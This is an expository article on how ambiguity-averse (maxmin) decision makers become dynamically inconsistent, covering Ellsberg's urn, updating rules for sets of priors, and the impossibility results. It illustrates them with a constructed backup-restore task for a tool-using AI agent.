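# Dynamic inconsistency of ambiguity-averse agents in multi-step tasks

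## What is an ambiguity-averse agent, and what would make it inconsistent over time?

An ambiguity-averse agent distrusts its own probabilities, so it considers several candidate sets of probabilities and guards against the worst. Such an agent can be dynamically inconsistent, which means that it makes a plan, learns something the plan already allowed for, and then prefers to do something other than what it planned for that case. This never happens to an agent that assigns a single probability to each event and updates by Bayes' rule. Decision theorists have mostly studied the conflict in people and idealised investors, but it is also relevant to AI agents that use software tools to work through long tasks and reconsider their course after every step.

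### Risk, ambiguity and Ellsberg's urn

An agent faces risk when it knows the probabilities, as in roulette, and ambiguity when it does not. This sense of "ambiguity" comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which described situations where reasonable people, even on reflection, do not act as if they had probabilities at all. Many writers trace the distinction to the economist Frank Knight, who separated "risk" from "uncertainty" in 1921. Machina and Siniscalchi's *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (2013) points out that Knight was distinguishing measurable odds from unmeasurable ones. He thought people would form a probability estimate and act on it in both cases, which Ellsberg denied.

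Ellsberg's best-known example is an urn with balls of three colours. In the version that Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use, it holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black. The other 80 are red or yellow, and the decision maker has no idea in what proportion. Someone draws one ball. Four bets are on offer, each with a prize of 10:

| Bet on | Black ball | Red ball | Yellow ball | Chance of winning |
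|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| red | 0 | 10 | 0 | anywhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 | anywhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2/3 |

Given a choice between a bet on black and a bet on red, most people choose black. Given a choice between a bet on "black or yellow" and a bet on "red or yellow", most choose "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet whose odds they know.

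No single probability distribution is consistent with both choices. Preferring black to red requires P(black) > P(red), but preferring "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" requires P(red) + P(yellow) > P(black) + P(yellow), which simplifies to P(red) > P(black). Attitudes to risk cannot explain the choices either, since every bet pays 10 or nothing.

The choices violate what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same in some event, that common payoff should not affect the choice between them. The bets on black and red both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Adding 10 to each bet's payoff on yellow turns them into bets on "black or yellow" and "red or yellow", and the preference flips. Siniscalchi notes in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that the same principle supports Bayesian updating and keeps later preferences consistent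 with earlier ones, so an agent that violates it in a one-shot bet is no longer guaranteed to be consistent over time.

Ellsberg offered the urn as a thought experiment. Later laboratory work supported his prediction fairly well, among actuaries and executives as well as students. Machina and Siniscalchi review an experiment in which MacCrimmon and Larsson varied the share of the known colour between 20 and 50 per cent and found the violations most frequent at one third. But the aversion shrinks a good deal when people price each bet separately instead of comparing two side by side, and Kahn and Sarin found subjects who preferred ambiguity when it concerned a small chance of escaping a loss.

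Decision theorists disagreed from the start about whether these choices are sensible. The standard objection is Howard Raiffa's, from 1961. Suppose you prefer black to red, and "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Then you should presumably prefer a coin flip between your two favourites to a coin flip between the two bets you rejected. But both coin flips give a 50 per cent chance of 10 whatever ball comes out, so they are the same gamble. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also regard the choices as a mistake. They argue that people carry over a habit that serves them well where an opponent can rig the odds, and apply it to an urn that nobody is rigging.

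### A set of priors and its worst case

The most widely used formal account takes the choices as reasonable. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which reached print in 1989, suppose that the decision maker has too little information to settle on one prior (a probability distribution it holds before seeing any evidence) and so keeps a whole set of them, C. It values an option f by the lowest expected utility that any prior in the set gives it:

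V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

Here u is the utility of the payoff and E_P is the expectation under P. The agent chooses the option with the highest V, which is why the rule is called maxmin expected utility.

For the urn, take C to be every distribution with P(black) = 1/3 and the remaining 2/3 split between red and yellow in any way, and let utility equal the payoff. The values are then:

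- Black: 10 × 1/3 = 10/3 under every prior.
- Red: 0, because the lowest value comes from the prior with no red balls.
- Black or yellow: 10/3, from the prior with no yellow balls, where only black can win.
- Red or yellow: 10 × 2/3 = 20/3 under every prior.

So the agent prefers black to red (10/3 against 0) and "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" (20/3 against 10/3), as Ellsberg expected. The worst prior depends on the bet. For the bet on red it is an urn without red balls, while for "black or yellow" it is an urn in which all 80 unknown balls are red. The agent does not believe that either urn is the actual one. It evaluates each option using the prior least favourable to that option, and much of the inconsistency over time comes from this.

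The pessimism need not be so extreme. Machina and Siniscalchi observe that a set of priors reproduces the choices as long as the unknown colour's probability ranges from somewhat below one third to somewhat above it. If P(red) lies between, say, 0.3 and 0.4, the bet on red is worth 3 and the bet on "black or yellow" is worth 6, still less than 10/3 and 20/3. Ellsberg proposed a milder rule, a weighted average of the expected payoff under one's best guess and the expected payoff under the worst reasonable distribution. The weight on the best guess reflects one's confidence in it. This rule is equivalent to maxmin with a smaller set of priors.

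An agent that follows the maxmin rule can violate the independence axiom of ordinary expected utility theory, which says that if you prefer f to g, you also prefer a mixture of f with any third option h to the same mixture of g with h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h is constant, meaning that it gives the same thing in every state of the world. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which says that an agent indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Together with some uncontroversial conditions, such as transitivity and continuity, these axioms hold exactly when the maxmin formula represents the agent's preferences for some set of priors and some utility function.

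Independence is weakened to allow for hedging. A bet on red and a bet on yellow are each worth 0 to the agent. A fair coin flip between them wins with probability 1/2 if the ball is either colour, so it is worth 10 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 10/3 however the 80 balls divide, because mixing the bets removes the ambiguity. The maxmin agent can give Raiffa the same answer. It values both of his coin flips at 5 and is indifferent between them, and it sees no reason why its preferences between the separate bets should survive a mixture that removes the ambiguity. This seems an adequate defence of a single choice, but it doesn't address a sequence of choices with information arriving in between. Gilboa and Schmeidler wrote in 1993 that a model of decision under uncertainty is doubtful if it cannot handle such sequences.

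### Plans, observations and two properties

A decision tree represents such a sequence as points where the agent chooses, points where it learns something, and a payoff at the end of each path. Suppose the agent learns whether the ball is yellow before it bets. If the ball is yellow, the agent receives a fixed amount k and has no choice to make. If it isn't, the agent must choose between betting on black and betting on red.

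A **plan** is a choice for every situation the agent may reach, including after each possible observation. "If the ball is not yellow, bet on red" is a complete plan for this tree. With k = 10, it pays the same as the one-shot bet on "red or yellow", so the agent can value it the same way.

The **order of information**, technically called a filtration, is the sequence in which the agent learns facts. Here the agent first learns whether the ball is yellow, then learns its exact colour. Learning first whether the ball is black would be a different order, even though the urn and the final knowledge are the same.

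An agent is **dynamically consistent** if the plan it judges best at the start still seems best to it at each later point the plan leads to. If such an agent plans to bet on red after hearing "not yellow", it is still content to do so when it hears "not yellow".

**Consequentialism** is the property that a later choice depends only on what can still happen, and not on ruled-out branches or past choices. (It is unrelated to the ethical doctrine of the same name.) Once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, k should make no difference to its choice between black and red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this property fact-based updating. Under their definition, if f and f′ have the same payoffs in every state where the event E holds, and so do g and g′, then an agent that has learned E ranks f against g the same way it ranks f′ against g′.

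A Bayesian with a single prior has both properties, and the reason takes only a few lines. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the possible observations. The law of iterated expectations splits the value of any plan f into one term per observation:

E_P[u(f)] = P(E₁) · E_P[u(f) | E₁] + … + P(Eₙ) · E_P[u(f) | Eₙ]

The plan's instructions for E₁ affect only the E₁ term, and the weights do not depend on the plan. The best plan must therefore contain the best continuation after every observation with positive probability. After observing E₁, a Bayesian maximises E_P[u(f) | E₁], which the original plan already maximised for that branch, so the agent has no reason to depart from it. This quantity involves only states in which E₁ is true, so the Bayesian also satisfies consequentialism.

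In the urn example, a plan to bet on red is worth 10·P(red) + k·P(yellow), and a plan to bet on black is worth 10/3 + k·P(yellow). The k term cancels when the two are compared. Learning that the ball is not yellow rescales P(red) and P(black) by the same factor, so the ranking of the two bets doesn't change.

For the maxmin agent the k term does not cancel, because k can change which prior is worst. Before the draw the agent prefers the plan with black if k = 0 and the plan with red if k = 10, which is Ellsberg's pattern again. A consequentialist agent must make the same choice after learning "not yellow" in both cases, so it will abandon its plan for one of the two values of k. Al-Najjar and Weinstein make this argument for ambiguity-averse preferences in general. Which plan fails depends on how the agent updates its set of priors. Sets with a property called rectangularity avoid the conflict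 for a given order of information.

### Agents that replan after every tool call

A tool-using AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The model reads its task, forms a plan and issues a tool call, such as a command to run, a file search or a database query. The program executes the call and adds the output to the record of the work so far. The model reads the longer record, plans again and issues another call, until it judges the task finished or reaches a limit.

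This loop is a decision tree in which each tool call is a choice and each output is an observation after which the agent can reverse its plan. A task with a hundred calls therefore gives it a hundred chances to do so. The agent also partly controls the order in which it gets information, for instance when it reads an error log before it runs a test. Ambiguity is common too, since an agent in an unfamiliar system will seldom have reliable odds that a backup is intact or that a "success" message is true. An agent can face all of this without being a maxmin agent, so the theory applies only to the extent that its choices follow a maxmin rule, whether because someone built the rule in or because training produced something similar.

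Most changes of course in such a loop are harmless. Suppose an agent plans to apply a patch and run the tests, keeping the patch if they pass and undoing it if they fail. If the tests fail and it undoes the patch, it is still following its plan. It would be dynamically inconsistent if, after the tests failed, it preferred to keep the patch despite having learned nothing beyond the failure it had planned for. If the agent sees an output it had never considered, it can't depart from its plan, because the plan has no branch for that output. This must happen often in real software work. Inconsistency from time discounting, where someone switches to a smaller reward merely because it has come close, is a separate subject, since the inconsistency discussed here arises only after the agent learns something.

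## How can one expected observation overturn the plan the agent judged best?

Three possible states, one check and one choice are enough to produce a reversal, and the restore task has only these parts. It is a constructed example that recasts Ellsberg's urn as a job for a software agent.

### The restore task

A service has gone down and an agent has to deal with it. Exactly one of these is true:

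- The live copy of the data is damaged and the backup is in format A. The agent knows that this has probability 1/3.
- The live copy is damaged and the backup is in format B.
- The live copy is intact, and the service will come back without a restore.

Format B and an intact copy have a combined probability of 2/3, but the agent has no idea how it divides between them. If format B has probability q, an intact copy has probability 2/3 − q, and q can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The agent's set of priors contains one distribution for each value of q. Format A corresponds to the black ball in the urn, format B to the red ball and an intact copy to the yellow ball.

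The agent first runs a check that reports only whether the live copy is intact. If it is, the agent has nothing left to decide. Otherwise, the agent must use tool A or tool B. It gets one attempt, and only the tool that matches the backup's format works.

The job has two versions that differ only in what earns the payoff. In **Task 1**, the payoff is 10 if the service ends up running, so an intact copy yields 10. In **Task 2**, the payoff is 10 only for a completed restore, perhaps because the operator wants to exercise the restore procedure, so an intact copy yields 0.

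| Task and plan | Format A | Format B | Copy intact | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, tool A if needed | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10/3 |
| Task 1, tool B if needed | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20/3 |
| Task 2, tool A if needed | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10/3 |
| Task 2, tool B if needed | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last column applies the maxmin rule. The payoffs and the set of priors match those of the four bets on the urn, so the values match too. The agent plans to use tool B in task 1 and tool A in task 2.

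### The same message in both tasks

Suppose the check returns "not intact". Both of the agent's plans include an instruction for this result. In both tasks, the agent now knows that the live copy is damaged and that the backup is in one of the two formats, and the right tool pays 10 while the wrong one pays nothing. The tasks differed only in the payoff for an intact copy, which the agent can no longer receive.

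A consequentialist agent must therefore choose the same tool in both tasks, but it planned to use a different tool in each. It abandons its plan for task 1 if it uses tool A, or its plan for task 2 if it uses tool B.

This argument holds for any rule the agent uses to revise its set of priors, as long as the result depends only on the message. The agent could apply Bayes' rule to all of the priors, to some of them, or use a different rule, and the revised set would still be the same in both tasks. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) gives the closest published version, with two pairs of bets on Ellsberg's urn and an announcement of whether the ball is yellow. The paper reports that each of three well-known updating rules reverses the plan in at least one of the pairs.

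They also use the example against backward induction, the standard method for solving a decision tree. It solves the last choice first, as if that choice were the whole problem, and then works back to the start. In the restore task the last choice is which tool to use, and this choice looks the same in both tasks when it is separated from the rest of the tree. Backward induction therefore can't produce a plan that uses tool B in one task and tool A in the other.

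If the agent regards the two formats as equally likely after the check, it is indifferent between the tools and can follow its plan in either task. Hanany and Klibanoff note this solution and show that adding a third option rules it out. In the restore task, this could be a tool C that recovers part of the data from either format, for a payoff of 6. Adding tool C doesn't change the agent's plans, because "tool C if needed" is worth 6 in task 1, against 20/3 for tool B, and 2 in task 2, against 10/3 for tool A.

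After "not intact", an agent that gives each format probability 1/2 values tools A and B at 5 and tool C at 6, so it now drops both plans. A maxmin agent stays with tool A in task 2 only if format A has probability at least 0.6 under every prior it still holds, and with tool B in task 1 only if that probability is at most 0.4 under every prior. No set of priors meets both conditions, so a maxmin agent that updates the same way in both tasks will strictly prefer to abandon at least one plan.

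The agent's preferences before and after the check do not logically contradict each other. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* explains that the starting preference between plans concerns what the agent would commit to if it could fix its later choice in advance. The preference between tools after the check concerns what it will actually pick. An agent can want to commit now to tool B and still want tool A after the check.

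### How the ruled-out branch hedges the plan

Tool B alone is a poor bet for this agent, because format B might have probability 0. But task 1 also rewards an intact copy, which hedges against format B being rare. If q is lower, an intact copy is more likely by the same amount, so the plan has a 2/3 chance of winning whatever q is.

When the check returns "not intact", the agent is left with a tool whose chance of working depends on q, and it no longer has a hedge against a low q.

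The agent also no longer knows the odds for tool A. At the start it knew that format A had probability 1/3, which is why it planned on tool A in task 2. By Bayes' rule, learning that the live copy is damaged changes that probability to (1/3) / (1/3 + q), which also depends on q. So in each task the agent began with a plan whose odds it knew, and after one truthful message it doesn't know the odds for either tool.

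The maxmin agent values "tool B if needed" in task 1 at the minimum over q of 10q + 10(2/3 − q), where the first term comes from restores and the second from intact copies. Each term has a minimum of 0, the first at q = 0 and the second at q = 2/3, but no single prior makes both terms 0, and their sum is 20/3 for every q. So the maxmin agent can't in general choose the best continuation branch by branch, as a Bayesian can, because the prior that is worst for a plan depends on the plan's payoffs in all the branches together.

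Suppose that the agent would pick tool A after the check reports "not intact". If the copy turns out to be intact, the plans "tool A if needed" and "tool B if needed" give equally good results for task 1. The agent will therefore think "tool A if needed" is better after one report and equally good after the other, even though it prefers "tool B if needed" before the check.

*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) rules out this pattern with an axiom called dynamic consistency. If an agent will find one option at least as good as another whatever it learns next, it must find that option at least as good now. The paper also describes an urn for which the axiom fails under prior-by-prior updating. The decision maker in that example knows more than the agent in the restore task, since red has probability 1/3 and the probability of blue lies between 1/6 and 1/2. The reversal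 can therefore occur even if the agent doesn't consider a probability of zero possible.

### The sure-thing principle and the general results

The agent's plans violate Savage's sure-thing principle, since the two tasks differ only in a payoff that both tools share. The violation matters for updating because of how Savage defined a preference "given E", where E is an event the agent may learn. He derived it from the preferences the agent holds at the start:

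f is at least as good as g given E if the agent weakly prefers "f if E, otherwise h" to "g if E, otherwise h".

The definition works only if the choice of h makes no difference, and Siniscalchi points out that this condition is the sure-thing principle. In the restore task, E is "not intact", f and g are the two tools, and h is the payoff for an intact copy. The agent prefers tool B when h = 10 and tool A when h = 0, so its starting preferences don't determine which tool is better given "not intact".

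*Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) shows that the converse also holds. Suppose an agent's later ranking of two actions always matches its earlier ranking of the corresponding plans, and never depends on the payoff on a ruled-out branch. Then the earlier ranking can't depend on that payoff either, so the agent satisfies the sure-thing principle for the events it may learn. More generally, Siniscalchi proves that if consequentialism holds, an agent with complete and transitive preferences is dynamically consistent exactly when its starting preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle and its later ones follow from them by Savage's definition. He calls this a folk theorem and traces it to Savage's 1954 book.

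Other versions of the result start from different assumptions. In *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, Ghirardato (2002) proves one formally in a fully subjective setting, where probabilities are derived from the agent's preferences instead of being supplied from outside. He shows that consequentialism, dynamic consistency and some weaker conditions together imply that the agent maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule.

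Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, do not assume consequentialism. They keep all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle and add dynamic consistency. They conclude that the agent's beliefs must still be a single probability distribution, updated by Bayes' rule. This seems to exclude an ambiguity-averse agent that stays consistent by letting ruled-out branches affect its choices.

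The answer depends on how strictly dynamic consistency is defined. Epstein and Le Breton require the agent to keep its earlier ranking of all plans that agree outside the event it has learned, including plans it would never have chosen. Hanany and Klibanoff require only that the chosen plan remain best among the feasible plans that agree with it outside that event. They show that no updating rule for maxmin preferences can always meet the stronger requirement, but that some rules meet the weaker one if they can depend on the original choice problem. The weaker requirement seems more relevant to an agent carrying out a task, because changing how it ranks two rejected plans never affects what it does.

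A parallel result holds for risk, where the agent knows all the probabilities. Here the independence axiom replaces the sure-thing principle, and an agent that violates independence can't be both consequentialist and dynamically consistent. Siniscalchi cites Peter Hammond (1988) and Mark Machina (1989) for this result. Hammond used it to defend expected utility. Machina concluded instead that an agent without expected-utility preferences should let its later choices depend on the risks it has already borne.

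Siniscalchi gives an example in which one of 100 numbered balls is drawn at random, and two plans pay the same amount if the number is above 11. Changing that amount from nothing to one million reverses the agent's ranking of the plans, as in the Allais paradox, a well-known violation of independence. But once the agent learns that the number is 11 or below, it ranks the two actions the same way in both cases, so in one of them its later ranking contradicts its original plan. The odds are known, so the conflict doesn't require ambiguity. It can arise whenever payoffs in one branch affect how the agent compares its options in another.

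The conflict also arises outside the maxmin rule. In the smooth ambiguity model, an agent weights the candidate priors and penalises an option for doing well under some and badly under others, instead of judging it only by the worst prior. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, characterise when such an agent can have both properties, and find a condition conceptually similar to rectangularity.

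Most of these arguments also assume what the literature calls reduction, meaning that the agent values a plan only by its payoff in each state and doesn't care when it learns things. The starting values in the restore task depend on this assumption too. An agent that rejected reduction might value "run the check, then use tool B" at less than an outright bet with the same payoffs, in which case its two plans need not conflict. Siniscalchi treats reduction as a substantive assumption, since some people care whether uncertainty resolves early or late.

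### Two out of three

Siniscalchi summarises these results as a choice among three things one might want from a theory: complete freedom in the agent's attitude to ambiguity, consequentialism, and dynamic consistency. A theory can have any two of them in full, or "a little bit of each", but not all three. In the restore task, the three ways of giving one up look like this:

| What the agent gives up | What it plans | What it does after "not intact" |
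|---|---|---|
| Some attitudes to ambiguity | the same tool in both tasks | uses that tool |
| Consequentialism | tool B in task 1, tool A in task 2 | follows the plan in each task |
| Dynamic consistency | tool B in task 1, tool A in task 2 | uses the same tool in both tasks |

Epstein and Schneider take the first route, requiring consistency only for one fixed order of information. Hanany and Klibanoff take the second. Siniscalchi takes the third, modeling an agent that foresees its own reversals.

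Al-Najjar and Weinstein find all three unattractive, which is part of their case against the Ellsberg choices. Under their test of rationality, taken from Gilboa and Schmeidler, a choice fails if the decision maker would regret it after seeing it analysed, with no new information. They think anyone who saw where the Ellsberg choices lead would be embarrassed. Siniscalchi accepts the test but thinks it should be applied at the beginning. In his view, if someone has seen the conflict and kept their preferences, a theorist who still objects is only expressing a personal taste. He does require, at a minimum, that preferences be transitive and not lead to an outcome that is worse in every state. For that reason he, like Al-Najjar and Weinstein, rejects agents that don't foresee their own replanning.

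Siniscalchi has the stronger argument on one point, because the impossibility results don't establish which of the three properties an agent should give up. But his defence relies on a decision maker who has reflected on the conflict and accepted it. For a software agent, its builders and users would have to do that reflecting. An operator who compared logs from the two tasks might well object if the agent responded to the same message with tool B in one task and tool A in the other, even though it would be following its original plan in both.

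## Does it matter whether the agent uses full Bayesian or maximum-likelihood updating?

An agent that revises its set of priors using only the check's message must abandon at least one of its two plans in the restore task. With full Bayesian updating it abandons tool B in task 1, and with maximum-likelihood updating it abandons tool A in task 2.

### The two rules

Suppose the agent learns that an event E has occurred. Under **full Bayesian updating**, also called prior-by-prior updating, it applies Bayes' rule to every prior that gave E a positive probability and keeps all the results:

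C_E = { P(· | E) : P in C and P(E) > 0 }

Under **maximum-likelihood updating**, it first discards every prior except those that gave E the highest probability, and then applies Bayes' rule to the rest:

C_E = { P(· | E) : P in C and P(E) ≥ Q(E) for every Q in C }

With either updating rule, the agent applies maxmin to the revised set C_E. This set depends only on C and E, so both updating rules satisfy consequentialism.

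Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, splits updating into two steps: deciding which priors are still plausible, and conditioning those on the observed event. Full Bayesian updating skips the first step, while maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the priors that gave the event the highest probability. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, gives the example of a saver who asks three experts whether the economy will grow, stay constant or shrink. Unemployment then rises, which rules out growth. The first expert had given the two remaining outcomes a combined probability of 5/12, the second 10/12 and the third 11/12. With full Bayesian updating, the saver still takes the first expert as seriously as the third, while with maximum-likelihood updating, the saver ignores everyone but the third, even though the second did almost as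 well.

Kovach credits Jaffray (1988) with first proposing full Bayesian updating. Pires derived it from axioms in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (2002). Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) proposed maximum-likelihood updating and gave axioms for it in a special case.

### What each rule does in the restore task

When the check returns "not intact", E consists of the two backup formats. If a prior gives format B probability q, it gives E probability 1/3 + q, and Bayes' rule updates the probability of format A to (1/3) / (1/3 + q).

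A full Bayesian agent keeps every q from 0 to 2/3, so format A's probability can be anything from 1/3 to 1. Tool A is worth 10/3 (its value at q = 2/3) and tool B is worth 0 (its value at q = 0), so the agent uses tool A.

A maximum-likelihood agent keeps only the prior q = 2/3, which made the message "not intact" certain. Format A now has probability 1/3 and format B 2/3. Tool A is again worth 10/3, but tool B is worth 20/3, so the agent uses tool B.

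| Updating rule | Probability of format A | Tool A | Tool B | Tool used | Plan abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | 1/3 to 1 | 10/3 | 0 | A | task 1 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/3 | 10/3 | 20/3 | B | task 2 |

The two tasks are the end points of a range in which an intact copy has a payoff of k, between 0 and 10. Before the check, "tool A if needed" is worth 10/3, because the worst prior makes an intact copy impossible. "Tool B if needed" is worth 2k/3, because the worst prior makes format B impossible. The agent therefore plans on tool A if k is below 5 and on tool B if k is above 5. Full Bayesian updating reverses the plan whenever k is above 5, and maximum-likelihood updating reverses it whenever k is below 5. Which rule causes fewer reversals therefore depends on the payoffs in the branches that the agent's observations rule out.

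The comparison changes if the agent can also choose tool C from the previous section, which yields 6 with either format. The full Bayesian agent now prefers tool C to tool A, which it values at 10/3, so it abandons its plan in both tasks. The maximum-likelihood agent still chooses tool B, which it values at 20/3, and abandons its plan only in task 2.

### Why the rules favour different tasks

Under Savage's definition, a maxmin agent's preference given E depends on h, the payoff if E does not occur. Gilboa and Schmeidler kept this definition and fixed a single h. If h is the best possible outcome, the agent ranks its options after learning E as if it would have received that outcome had E not occurred. They call this updating pessimistic because the agent treats E as a disappointment.

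They proved that this is the same as maximum-likelihood updating when a convex capacity generates the set of priors. A capacity ν assigns each event a number between 0 and 1, with 0 for the impossible event and 1 for the certain one, and an event's number is never smaller than that of any event it contains. Unlike a probability, ν(F or G) need not equal ν(F) + ν(G) when F and G can't both happen. The capacity is convex if ν(F or G) + ν(F and G) ≥ ν(F) + ν(G) for all events F and G. The set it generates, called its core, contains every probability distribution that gives each event F a probability of at least ν(F).

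The restore task meets this condition. Its capacity gives 1/3 to format A, 0 to format B, 0 to an intact copy, 2/3 to "format B or intact" and 1/3 to each of the other two pairs. The agent's priors are exactly the distributions that give each of these events at least that much probability. The best outcome is 10, and task 1 is the task in which an intact copy pays 10. Under maximum-likelihood updating, the agent must therefore rank the tools as it ranked its plans for task 1. Adding tools can't change that as long as none of them pays more than 10.

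A high payoff on the ruled-out branch has this effect because it changes which prior is worst. When an intact copy has a high payoff, the worst prior is the one that gave "not intact" the highest probability. In task 1 that prior is q = 2/3. It gives the lowest value for both plans (for tool B all the priors tie), and it is the only prior that a maximum-likelihood agent keeps.

Setting h to the worst outcome instead gives what Gilboa and Schmeidler call the optimistic rule. *Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs* (Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, 2009) writes it as ν(F and E) / ν(E). In the restore task, this gives format A the value (1/3) / (1/3) = 1, so the agent becomes certain that tool A will work. It follows its plan for task 2 and abandons its plan for task 1.

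The axiom for full Bayesian updating also links the later preference to a plan, but the payoff on the ruled-out branch now varies with the option. Pires requires that if the agent, knowing E, is indifferent between f and a sure payoff y, then it was indifferent at the start between y and "f if E, otherwise y". For a consequentialist maxmin agent whose priors all give E positive probability, this holds exactly when the agent updates every prior. The value of f given E, with utility equal to payoff, is then the number y that solves

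y = min over P in C of [ P(E) · E_P(f | E) + (1 − P(E)) · y ]

For tool A, the right-hand side is the minimum over q of 10/3 + (2/3 − q)y, which gives y = 10/3. For tool B, it is the minimum over q of 10q + (2/3 − q)y, which gives y = 0. In effect, the agent values tool A as if an intact copy yielded 10/3, and tool B as if it yielded nothing.

Pires's axiom implies that a full Bayesian agent never reverses its plan when it must choose after E between a risky action and a sure payoff y, and the ruled-out branch also yields y. This could easily arise in practice when the agent can either try a repair or stop, and stopping leaves it with what it would have had anyway.

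Gilboa and Schmeidler's characterisation doesn't extend to every set of priors. Cheng gives a counterexample with three states and a set of priors that contains (1/2, 0, 1/2), (0, 1/2, 1/2), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and all mixtures of them. E consists of the first two states. Only the third prior gives E its highest probability, 2/3, so after E a maximum-likelihood agent values a bet of 1 on the first state at 1/2, the same as a sure 1/2. Now suppose the third state pays the best outcome, 1. At the start, the plan with the bet on E is worth 1/2 and the plan with a sure 1/2 on E is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers the second plan even though it would be indifferent after E. If the third state pays 2 or more, the agent is also indifferent at the start, because the prior (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) then gives the lowest value for both plans. Cheng also gives the first axioms for maximum-likelihood updating that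 cover all maxmin preferences.

### Arguments for keeping or discarding priors

Pires grants that full Bayesian updating is extreme, since the agent keeps priors that made the observation very unlikely. She defends it by arguing that a maxmin agent is cautious and wouldn't reject a prior unless it was sure the prior was false. This describes the agent's attitude fairly. In the restore task, discarding priors replaces complete ignorance about format B with an exact probability of 2/3 after a single yes-or-no message. It is hard to see how that message could justify so much confidence.

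Another argument for updating every prior comes from a stricter way of comparing options, in which the agent ranks f above g only if f has the higher expected utility under every prior, and otherwise leaves them unranked. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) explains that full Bayesian updating keeps this unanimous ranking dynamically consistent. Reversals can appear once the agent uses the maxmin rule to choose between unranked options. In the restore task, tool B is better than tool A if q is above 1/3 and worse if q is below 1/3, both before and after the check and in both tasks. The better tool under each prior therefore never changes, and the unanimous ranking stays consistent. However, the agent can't use that ranking to choose a tool, because B is better under some priors and A is better under others, which leaves the two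 unranked.

Eichberger and colleagues compare three updating rules for agents that are partly optimistic, giving some weight to the best outcome as well as the worst. Only the generalised Bayesian rule, the counterpart of full Bayesian updating for capacities, leaves the degree of optimism unchanged. The Dempster–Shafer rule, which coincides with maximum-likelihood updating when a convex capacity generates the priors, makes the agent fully pessimistic about the ambiguity that remains, while the optimistic rule makes it fully optimistic.

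The main argument against keeping every prior is that the agent may fail to learn. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, mention a coin of unknown bias, for which even 100 tosses leave a full Bayesian agent's range of probabilities for the next toss unchanged. (Long runs of observations raise questions of their own, which a later section covers.)

Discarding priors can also make the result depend on the order in which information arrives. Kovach gives an example with four states, whose probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 − β, 1/4 + 2β and 1/4 − β, where β lies between 0 and 1/8. If a maximum-likelihood agent learns at once that the state is one of the first two, it keeps only β = 0 and gives each of them probability 1/2. If it first learns only that the fourth state is false, it keeps only β = 1/8. When it then learns that the third is also false, it has the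 same evidence as before but gives the first two states probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. A full Bayesian agent ends with a range from 1/2 to 2/3 for the first state in either case. The order dependence could matter for a software agent, which may get the same information from one command or from two in succession.

### Rules in between

Kovach's **partial Bayesian updating** lets the agent discard only the priors that predicted the observation badly. It keeps a prior P if

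P(E) ≥ ρ · (highest probability that any prior in C gives E)

and then applies Bayes' rule. The threshold ρ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the rule is full Bayesian updating, and at 1 it is maximum-likelihood updating.

In the restore task the highest probability of "not intact" is 1, so the agent keeps the priors with 1/3 + q ≥ ρ. If ρ is at most 1/3, it keeps them all. Above that, the worst remaining prior for tool B has q = ρ − 1/3, and the values are:

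- Tool A: 10/3, since the agent always keeps q = 2/3.
- Tool B: 10(ρ − 1/3)/ρ = 10 − 10/(3ρ).

These are equal at ρ = 1/2. With a lower threshold, the agent uses tool A and abandons its plan for task 1, and with a higher one, it uses tool B and abandons its plan for task 2. At exactly 1/2 it is indifferent and can follow either plan. If tool C is available, the agent no longer follows either plan at ρ = 1/2, because tool C is worth 6 and the other two tools are worth 10/3 each. It abandons both plans at every threshold below 5/6. Kovach allows ρ to differ between events, but the event is the same in both tasks, so the agent can't use a different threshold for each.

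Cheng's **relative maximum-likelihood updating** shrinks the set of priors instead of discarding some of them. The agent moves every prior a fraction α of the way towards the priors that gave E the highest probability, then applies Bayes' rule. In the restore task, q ranges from 2α/3 to 2/3 after the move, so tool B is worth 20α/(1 + 2α). The agent switches from tool A to tool B at α = 1/4, where it uses the same priors as under Kovach's rule with ρ = 1/2.

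The restore task has only one unknown number, so the two rules can differ only in scale. With more unknowns, they can differ in which priors they keep. In Kovach's example, Cheng's rule with α = 1/2 discards a prior that gave the observation probability 0.8 and keeps one that gave it 0.65. Kovach's axioms forbid this because they require an agent that keeps a prior to also keep every prior that gave the observation a higher probability. That requirement seems reasonable if the agent discards priors based on likelihood.

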